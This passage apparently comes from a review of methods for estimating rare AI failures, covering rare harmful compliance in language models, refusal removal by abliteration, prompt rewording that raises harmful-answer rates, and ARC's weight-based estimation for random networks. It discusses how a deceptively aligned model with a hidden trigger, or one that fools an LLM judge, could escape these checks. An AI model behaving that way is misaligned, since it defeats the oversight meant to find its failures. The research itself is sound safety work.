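With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0$, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate both give a loss of 2.96. A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, but the size of that loss then depends on $\varepsilon$. At the value Parulekar and Liu used for their symmetric comparison, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for one with a probability of $10^{-5}$. Their choice of $\varepsilon$ looks arbitrary, although they report that the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied it over four orders of magnitude.

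Under the symmetric loss, splitting beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. Under losses that penalize underestimates more heavily, including the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. The search methods' earlier win therefore seems to have depended partly on the fitted correction, which reduced the penalty for their many zeros. These results are encouraging for estimating from activations, but splitting's advantage was concentrated among the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are the least certain. Splitting also takes more computation than QLD.

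### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton varied the input and made the output deterministic, whereas most later researchers fix the prompt and let the output vary. Language models normally choose each token at random, so a model might refuse the same harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let it choose tokens at random and repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

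They estimate such probabilities with little compute by importance sampling from a less safe version of the same model. They create this version by activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, and the importance weights correct for this.

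The weights can easily become extreme, because each is a product of ratios, one for every token in the answer. If the original model assigned each of 200 tokens 90% of the probability that the altered model did, the weight would be $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion. Angell and colleagues therefore use the altered model to generate only the beginning of an answer and the original model to generate the rest, so that the ratio for each remaining token is exactly 1. They can also blend the two models' predictions. With these adjustments, their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$.

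Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the estimate. When another model reworded each request in 25 harmless-looking ways, the estimate for one request to Phi-4 rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$. The lower figure is too small to check by sampling, but a shift this large shows that an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to others. This matters particularly for deceptive alignment. In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves from 2032 onwards, the bad answer is nearly certain once the model receives a triggering input, but such inputs are rare.

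Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on the length of words and sentences. They also asked how often it writes a text to which it gives an unusually high or low probability. Their method, which comes from simulations in physics, works as follows:

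1. Have the model continue a fixed opening for 100 tokens.
2. Cut the story at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new version or go back to the old one, with odds that favor extreme scores.
4. Repeat this many times with gradually stronger preferences for high scores, and then for low ones.
5. Combine all the stories with some ordinary samples, using weights that cancel the preferences.

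If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes the story $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is its score, the stories at each stage follow the distribution

$$p_\lambda(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the preference.

Dorman and colleagues used about 400 million tokens for each of the two measures, and the same number for naive sampling. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million ordinary stories, in which an event rarer than about $2\times10^{-7}$ would probably not appear. The new method gave estimates orders of magnitude below that limit, but naive sampling could not confirm them. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The method also found interesting stories, including one about a rhinoceros in which the syllable "ru" was repeated dozens of times. The model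 still gave some texts of this kind a fairly high probability.

Splitting can also work on text while the model is writing it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers at once and pause every few tokens to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They give each group about the same number of continuations, however small its share of the total probability. If a group holds 1% of the probability and gets a quarter of the continuations, each of its continuations has 1/25 the weight of an ordinary sample. At the end, they add up the weights of the answers that show the rare behavior. The estimate is correct on average however they choose the groups, but a poor choice makes it noisier.

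For their rarest reported case of toxic stories, they used a 33-million-parameter version of TinyStories. From about a million ordinary samples, they estimated the chance of a toxic story after one opening at $1.24\times10^{-5}$. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, a modest gain. They also tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the Llama results they highlight are for much more common events, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

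A clearer advantage of Weighted Ensemble is that the original model writes every word, so researchers can reuse the samples if they change their definition of harmful text. In another test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story until such stories were nearly seven times as common. Estimates from the reused Weighted Ensemble samples were off by at most 14%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 58% because its altered model had been tuned to the narrower definition.

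### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire, estimate the rate of a rare failure from models in which it is common. They start with Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing requests. At each token, they mix the logits of the two models, where $\alpha=0$ gives the abliterated model and $\alpha=1$ gives the original. They measure how often the mixed models comply with a harmful request, and find that once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rises. They then extend the line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

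For example, if the mixed model complies 10% of the time at $\alpha=0.6$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha=0.7$, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. The original model should then comply about once in 100,000 times. A hundred runs at each setting would be enough to see both of the higher rates. But the result is sensitive to chance. If 2 of the 100 runs at $\alpha=0.7$ complied instead of 1, the estimate would be $1.6\times10^{-4}$, which is 16 times as high. Using more settings reduces this problem, as long as the line is straight.

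Pernice and Aranguri's method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling, but the task was easier than estimating a probability. They took requests with which the original model never complied in 100 runs and tried to predict which would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. A method could sort these requests correctly even if all its probability estimates were ten times too high. Their method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the abliterated model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights stable.

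Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead of across models. Most of the team works at the AI company Anthropic. They first estimate, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behavior. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and predict how high the worst one would be in a much larger set. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the highest probability $p(n)$ among $n$ prompts should often follow

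$$-\log p(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in prompts then halves the exponent, so the worst in 10,000 should have a probability of 1%, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10%. A behavior that nobody saw in testing could be common for some user after release.

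They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific sentence of instructions instead of sampling whole answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

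The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they do not study shifts in that distribution, which are ARC's main reason for wanting to estimate rare events.

### Whether looking inside the model helps

The six methods differ in what they take from inside the model, and in how they obtain examples of the failure:

| Work | Rarest event tested | Gain over naive sampling | Use of internals | Examples of the event |
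|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | $10^{-9}$ | Tested against other estimators | Final activations | Synthetic activations |
| Dorman and colleagues | Below $2\times10^{-7}$ | Reaches orders of magnitude lower | None for readability | Rewritten stories |
| Liu and colleagues | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ | Up to 2.2 times | Activations, for grouping | The model's own answers |
| Pernice and Aranguri | About $10^{-5}$ | Up to 30 times, for sorting requests | Logits and a removed direction | Answers by mixed models |
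| Angell and colleagues | About $10^{-4}$ | 10 to 20 times | A steering vector | Answers by an altered model |
| Jones and colleagues | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Up to 900 times fewer prompts | Output probabilities | Mostly a sentence chosen in advance |

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they ran the same method with and without the model's internals. When they grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were, the method needed more than twice as many samples as naive sampling. When they first grouped the stories by the model's activations and switched to toxicity later, it did as well as naive sampling or up to 2.2 times better. They suggest that a story's first few words rarely look toxic, but the activations may already reflect whether it will become toxic.

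This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from one opening and they selected these versions from a larger set. For another opening, with a probability of about $4\times10^{-5}$, grouping by toxicity alone gave an average estimate at least as accurate as that of any version with activations. On Llama, activations reduced the error from 32–61% to 14–26% in three categories of harmful request, but this was for the more common events, with only five runs each.

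None of these methods required understanding the model. Liu and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group similar activations without knowing what the activations represented, and a steering vector is just the difference between two averages. A model's internals can evidently contain useful information about rare behaviour, but these experiments don't test whether an explanation of how the model works would be more useful.

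Most of these methods would fail on a model that hides its failures well. If it misbehaves only after a particular trigger, sampling answers to prompts without the trigger will not reveal the misbehaviour. Removing its tendency to refuse requests may not help either, because a hidden plan may have nothing to do with refusals. Forecasts from the worst test prompts could also miss the misbehaviour, because the trigger may lie outside the trend and ten prompts without it would give no warning. Angell and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that their judge, another language model, fails to recognize.

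Splitting on activations comes closest to what ARC wants because it needs no input that causes the failure. But it fits its distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. If the trigger moved the activations in a direction where they normally vary little, the method could greatly underestimate the failure's probability. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety.

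The problem has been useful to people outside ARC. Researchers at Anthropic and several universities have worked on versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave Angell and colleagues a grant through its Alignment Project. But none of them deduced an estimate from a network's weights or gave an estimator an explanation of the network's structure, so their success is not yet evidence for ARC's theory. Their success may even make it harder to show that the theory is useful in practice. An estimator that merely matched naive sampling would be of little use to a developer who could already do 10 times better with a steered model. ARC's approach would have to be shown to help with failures that neither altered models nor ordinary prompts bring out, and none of these researchers tested it on such a case.

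## Predicting the average output of random networks from their weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu of the language-model experiments), Victor Lecomte, Winer, George Robinson, Hilton and Christiano published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. For wide networks with few layers, this takes far fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

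### One network and its average

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by an $n\times n$ matrix of weights. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function $\phi$ to each number in the result:

$$M_\theta(x)=W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

Here $n$ is the width, $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. In the main experiments $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The team draws every weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard starting point for training ReLU networks. The inputs are $n$ independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the aim is to estimate

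$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_n)}[M_\theta(X)],$$

which is one average for each of the $n$ outputs.

The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over inputs. Most theory about wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the possible weights. That would make this problem trivial, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive, which makes the average over all networks zero. The average for a single network is usually not zero. With one hidden ReLU layer, it is typically about 0.8 away from zero, while the output itself varies by about 1.2 from input to input.

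Naive sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so the total time for a fixed number of layers is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### Passing a distribution through a layer

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants and estimates these from the cumulants of the layer before. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how three values vary together in a way that their means and covariances do not account for. Cumulants of every order follow from the rule

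$$\mathbb{E}[X_{i_1}\cdots X_{i_k}]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_{i_s}:s\in S],$$

where the sum runs over every way $\pi$ of dividing the $k$ variables into groups. For two variables it reduces to the familiar statement that the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance.

In a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Higher cumulants therefore measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. They are small in a wide random network, because each neuron adds up many randomly weighted inputs, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. For example, the third-order cumulant of three different neurons shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ or faster.

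Multiplying by a weight matrix is the easy step. If the values in a layer have means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, the values after the multiplication have means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$, and similar exact rules hold for the higher orders. The activation function is harder, because the average of a ReLU depends on the whole shape of the distribution. The simplest approach is to assume that the value entering the ReLU follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

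$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}]=\mu\,G(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,g(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $g$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $G$ is the probability of a value below that point. A similar formula gives the variance.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two neurons in its first layer. Before the ReLU, the neurons have the values $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$ and $1.6x_1-1.2x_2$. An estimator that uses only means and variances proceeds as follows:

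1. Both values have mean 0. Their variances are $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$ and $1.6^2+1.2^2=4$.
2. After the ReLU, the formulas give the first neuron a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and the other a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 1.36.
3. A neuron in the next layer adds the first output to half of the other. Its mean is $0.40+0.5\times0.80=0.80$ and its variance is $0.34+0.25\times1.36=0.68$.
4. The estimator assumes that this sum also follows a bell curve. Its formula then gives an average of 0.87 after the next ReLU.

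The right answer is 0.80. The two outputs are never negative, so their sum is never negative, and the second ReLU changes nothing. But a bell curve with mean 0.80 and variance 0.68 has 17% of its probability on negative values that the real sum never takes, and replacing them with zero raises the estimate.

Everything up to step 3 is exact. The values entering the first ReLU follow bell curves, and the two neurons are independent because $0.6\times1.6=0.8\times1.2$. The team's method is exact for any network with one hidden layer because the values entering its ReLUs also follow bell curves. The error in step 4 arises because the sum doesn't follow a bell curve. In a layer of 256 neurons with both positive and negative weights, the sum is much closer to one, and higher cumulants can correct for some of the remaining difference.

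### Why the simple version loses accuracy

To follow cumulants of higher order through an activation function, the team replaces the function with a polynomial. The method chooses a separate polynomial for each neuron, by writing the activation function as a Hermite expansion. This is a sum of standard polynomials ($1$, $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on), adjusted to the neuron's estimated mean and variance. Cutting the sum off at some degree leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest average squared error under the neuron's bell curve. For a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, the first terms are

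$$\text{ReLU}(z)\approx0.399+0.5z+0.199(z^2-1).$$

This gives 1.997 at $z=2$ and $-0.003$ at $z=-2$, both almost exactly right. At $z=0$ it gives 0.199 instead of 0. At $z=4$ it gives 5.4 instead of 4, but values that high occur only about once in 30,000 draws.

The expansion leads to a formula for the covariance of two neurons after the activation function. If their values before it are $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, jointly Gaussian, then

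$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,c_k^{(i)}c_k^{(j)}\,\text{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k,$$

where the numbers $c_k$ come from the two Hermite expansions. For two ReLU neurons with mean 0 and variance 1, this begins $0.25\,C+0.08\,C^2$, where $C$ is their covariance before the ReLU. At width 256, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around $1/16$. The second term is then only 2% of the first, and the method can safely leave it out.

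The same shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself, because $C$ is then the variance, which is 1 here however wide the network is. The first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU, but the true variance is 0.34. The method would make this error at every neuron, and widening the network would not reduce it.

The team therefore treats repeated neurons separately, with what it calls power cumulants. Instead of expanding only the activation function, it also expands the function's square and higher powers. A neuron's variance then comes from the average of its squared output, which the method can calculate directly from the bell curve. When a neuron appears twice in a third-order cumulant, the method uses the identity

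$$\kappa[\phi_i,\phi_i,\phi_j]=\kappa[\phi_i^2,\phi_j]-2\,\kappa[\phi_i]\,\kappa[\phi_i,\phi_j],$$

where $\phi_i$ is short for $\phi(Z_i)$. No cumulant on the right contains the same neuron twice, so the terms that the method leaves out shrink as the network gets wider.

Another correction applies when the highest order the method tracks, $K$, is odd. Most cumulants of order $K+1$ are small enough to ignore, but those in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger, and ignoring them would lose the accuracy gained from the lower orders. For $K=1$, these larger cumulants are the variances, and the means alone don't determine how much of a neuron's distribution the ReLU will cut off. The method therefore keeps one extra number per layer, the full trace, which adds up the cumulants of order $K+1$ whose neurons come in pairs. A single total is enough because the next layer mixes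 all the neurons with random weights.

When the team removed both corrections, the method no longer kept up with sampling, and its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, which the theory had predicted. Christiano, Neyman and Xu's 2022 version of mean propagation tracked only the means, so it had one of these faults. ARC writes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it discovered the necessary details only because its goal was to outperform sampling. This is good evidence that a measurable standard can improve the theory, since ARC had published the general method more than three years earlier without these details.

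### What the team proved

Both of the paper's main theorems concern networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and random weights of the kind described above. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may depend on the width, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Theorem 5.1 states that there is an estimation procedure $\mathbb{G}$ whose error for every output $i$ satisfies

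$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i-\mathbb{E}_X[M_\theta(X)]_i\big)^2\Big]=O(\varepsilon^2)$$

and which runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. This matches sampling up to a constant factor. Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that $\varepsilon^2=O(1/n^2)$, which restricts it to fairly accurate estimates. Under that condition, the procedure can run in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$.

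Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of about $1/n^K$, so the procedure uses the smallest $K$ for which this is below $\varepsilon^2$. The computation grows quickly with $K$, because there are about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$ and passing them through a weight matrix takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. At width 256, the third-order cumulants alone fill an array of nearly 17 million numbers. For $K\ge3$, the team found a way to store the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, using about $n^{K-1}$ numbers. This factorized version gives exactly the same estimate in $1/n$ of the time, up to constant factors, and Theorem 5.2 relies on it.

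The theorems do not quite cover the experiments, because they assume polynomial activation functions and the experiments use ReLU. The most detailed proof is also for a simpler procedure that does not use Hermite expansions. For the Hermite version, the technical supplement sketches in detail how the proof changes. The team believes that both theorems hold for more general activation functions, but the results for ReLU are currently based on measurements.

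The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights. The method could make much larger errors on a few networks, and someone who chose the weights deliberately could make it fail.

### Results up to width 256

The team tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds for each configuration. It used averages over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples as the true values, which required far more computation than any of the tested methods was allowed. It then compared each method's mean squared error with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations.

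At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling. Sampling's error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it would have needed about 1,000 times as many operations to match them. With 4 hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's in most settings. With 8 hidden layers, the new method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard way of choosing inputs more evenly than at random, improved sampling by up to about 10 times, which is too little to close most of the gap on the shallowest networks.

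The method's main weakness is that it does worse on deeper networks. The team conjectures that the error grows roughly as $(L/n)^K$, and its measurements fit this fairly well for deeper networks. Going from 2 to 8 hidden layers would then multiply the error by $4^4=256$ when $K=4$. The factorized version would also need about 12 times as much compute, while sampling would need only three times as much. Together, these changes would shrink the method's advantage over sampling by a factor of about 1,000, enough to eliminate the advantage it has at 2 layers. The error from sampling does not increase with depth.

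A wider network would restore the advantage, according to the theorems. But at small widths, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. A related difficulty, raised in a comment on Eric Neyman's 2025 progress post, is that many series of this kind never formally converge, which starts to matter when the budget is large. The team does not know whether a method of this kind can match sampling on a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks to zero, or on networks whose depth keeps growing.

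Results were similar for two other activation functions, tanh and GELU, though for these the method evaluates the function at 100 chosen points instead of using an exact formula. ARC concedes in a footnote that this is "arguably not 'sample-free'" and therefore perhaps not mechanistic, and leaves the question to future work. This matters little here, but it shows that leaving "mechanistic" undefined causes problems even in ARC's best example.

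The new method needs fewer operations than sampling, but ARC says that it is often slower overall. On the same hardware, it still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently in Python. It also repeats calculations that a better program could skip, and the team left these out of its operation counts. For example, the cumulant of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is the same in any order, but the code computes it for every order. With fourth-order cumulants, avoiding such repetition would reduce the multiplications in the matrix step to about 16% of the current number. The team expects that better code, which nobody has written yet, would close most of the gap in speed.

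### Rare events in a random network

The same paper also covers low-probability estimation, the problem that led ARC to this work. The team replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3, which is extremely small for some neurons.

These networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, and the method tracked cumulants up to the third order. With about the same number of operations, sampling could do 5,695 runs, so it could not usefully estimate probabilities much below $1/5{,}695$, or about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that. It was more accurate than every other method tested down to probabilities of around $2\times10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling's limit. Below that, no method was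 much better than always estimating zero.

The second-best method estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of each final neuron from samples, then used the same Hermite expansion as the new method for the last step. The two methods differ only in how they obtain the cumulants, so calculating them from the weights was more accurate than estimating them from samples. A method that used only sampled means and variances, much like Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference, did worse than both. It did about as well as one that calculated those means and variances from the weights, which suggests that most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

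ARC did not get this result for rare events in language models, where methods that search for the rare output beat extrapolation. But the comparison here did not include importance sampling, which might do very well with Gaussian inputs and a network this simple. The test therefore shows only that the new method beats naive sampling and extrapolation from samples.

### Training without samples

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can use it to train a network. The team demonstrated this with mechanistic distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a random one (the teacher) without running either on any inputs. The teacher had width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers.

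The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. To calculate it, the team treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and passed means and covariances through it. If $A$ is one of the teacher's outputs and $B$ is the student's, the loss for that output is

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2+\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

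The team then trained the student for 256 steps, each of which adjusted its weights to lower this estimate. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar number of operations. The new approach worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

The team suggests two reasons. First, the method is accurate for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Second, the estimate's errors are systematic, so they can push the weights the same wrong way at every step, while errors from random sampling tend to cancel out across steps.

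This is a proof of concept rather than an improvement on existing training. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, Fischer and colleagues had already used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on real data, images of handwritten digits, and formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron date back to Frey and Hinton in 1999. ARC's contribution is to extend the approach to cumulants of any order and to show how the error depends on the width.

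### Half-spaces and other random products

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first succeeded with the new standard on a geometry problem, which Neyman describes in a 2025 ARC post. An estimator receives $k$ random directions and has to find the probability that a random vector points at least partly along all of them. The vectors that meet this condition for any one direction fill half of the space, so the probability is the share of the space that all $k$ halves have in common. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active.

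If the directions were at right angles, the answer would be $2^{-k}$, which is also the estimate under the presumption of independence. But random directions are never quite at right angles. If two directions are 84 degrees apart, for instance, the probability is 26.7% instead of 25%. With many directions, these differences combine in complicated ways.

ARC's method adds one direction at a time. After each one, it replaces the exact description of the shared region with a polynomial of limited degree, which keeps the calculation manageable. At the end, it computes the polynomial's exact average. The obvious way of fitting the polynomial takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow to compete with sampling. Writing the polynomials in Hermite form reduced this to about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

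ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the idea to any problem of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)\big],$$

where the $c_i$ are random and known to the estimator. In the half-space problem, each factor is 1 if $x$ lies in the allowed half and 0 otherwise. If each factor instead checks one clause of a random logical formula, the average is the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the whole formula. The estimator multiplies in one factor, simplifies the result and repeats. When it simplifies, it keeps the information most likely to matter for the factors still to come. It can work out what that is in advance, because it knows the distribution from which those factors come.

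ARC's method roughly matched or beat sampling on half-spaces and random formulas, apart from logarithmic factors. It was still behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, which adds up a product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. In 2025 Neyman had listed permanents among the problems ARC had solved, but for matrices with entries of $-1$ and $1$. The 2026 notes call that version trivial because its terms are uncorrelated, so the list of successes is slightly less impressive than it first appeared.

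The successful cases are all highly symmetric. Neyman reports that ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a lopsided distribution. He expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs because they use the same weights at every step, so interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance. In his 2026 post for ARC, Winer suggests that having so many separate problems is an advantage, because ARC could give them to academics who already know the relevant mathematics. One could extend the MLP work to transformers, and another could study a system from physics.

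### A network with one trained layer

None of these estimators receives an explanation, because random weights have no learned structure to explain. In 2025, Neyman described ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network as unfinished. That network has one very wide hidden layer. The weights into the layer are random, and training adjusts only the weights out of it.

Cumulant propagation fails after even this much training. Training can set the outgoing weights so that many small high-order effects add up, and the cumulants the method drops may then be the largest. Suppose the trained network calculates the product of three of its inputs. The product has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard bell curve, but its fourth-order cumulant is 24 and its sixth-order cumulant is 3,000. Both are zero for a bell curve.

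ARC's plan is to approximate the network's whole function by a polynomial in its inputs, and to give the estimator the coefficients as an explanation. If $1/\varepsilon^2$ is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, all the coefficients the estimator needs fit within the permitted length of the explanation. ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn them while the network trains. To turn the coefficients into an average, the estimator still has to add up an infinite series of increasingly complicated products. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but otherwise it needs a faster method, which ARC did not yet have. ARC said in 2026, in a reply to comments on the forum version of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that it was studying such products in their own right, partly because harder MLP cases appear to need them.

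A solution would be the first evidence from a trained network for the explanation and finding claims, but that evidence would be limited. The coefficients describe what the network computes, and with only one trained layer there is little else to explain. Neyman calls the setting fairly narrow.

### From random weights to trained ones

The May 2026 result confirms the estimation claim for wide, shallow MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. It is a real success because the comparison with sampling was fair in terms of operations and the method could have failed. But this setting is close to the most favorable one for this kind of method, since the values in a wide random network are already nearly Gaussian. The broader conjecture goes much further. The team points out that it would imply one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules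 and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates an explanation each time training changes the weights, so that the estimate stays accurate. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

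The team's proposal for trained networks borrows what the mathematician Terence Tao calls the dichotomy between structure and randomness. The estimator would divide the weights into a structured part, which training has selected because it improves performance, and a random part. In a simple case, training might add one strong pattern to an otherwise random weight matrix. The estimator could then follow that pattern's effect in detail and apply something like cumulant propagation to the rest. More generally, the explanation would describe a new distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained network looks like a typical random draw from it. This description would also be a compressed version of the network, which fits ARC's best guess about what explanations are.

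ARC concedes in a footnote that this probably does not work as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function, such as a hash, to its own weights. The structure that matters for its behavior could then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights would not reveal it.

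## An open contest to beat sampling

ARC's researchers designed and ran the tests of their own method on random networks. In May 2026 they opened the problem to everyone through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the machine-learning competition host AIcrowd. A white-box method uses a network's internals, but entrants may use any method, including plain sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. People with no stake in the theory can now challenge that expectation by entering methods that use sampling.

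### The task and the score

Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron over random inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score. AIcrowd computes its reference answers by running each network on a billion inputs. This leaves a squared error of about $2\times10^{-10}$, which is far smaller than the differences between serious entries.

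A counting tool called flopscope adds up the arithmetic operations, so faster hardware is no advantage. In Phase 1, entrants could run other code outside the tool and pay for it by the second. Phase 2 forbids this. If a program uses $C$ operations out of a budget $B$, its score on each network is

$$\text{mean squared error}\times\max(0.1,\ C/B),$$

and lower is better. A program that exceeds the budget gets an estimate of zero for every neuron. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these settings:

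| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.7\times10^{11}$ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ | $100,000 |

One run of a network with width $n$ and $L$ layers takes about $2n^2L$ operations, so the budget in every round is enough for about 65,000 runs.

The scoring rule treats sampling and formulas differently. If each run takes $c$ operations and the output has variance $V$, then after $N$ runs a sampler has a squared error of $V/N$ and has used a fraction $cN/B$ of its budget $B$. The product of the two is $Vc/B$, so above a tenth of the budget, a sampler's score doesn't depend on how long it runs. A participant called 01-1 checked this and found that 3.7 times as much computation changed the score only from $2.75\times10^{-7}$ to $2.74\times10^{-7}$. A formula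 with a fixed error scores better the less computation it uses, down to a tenth of the budget.

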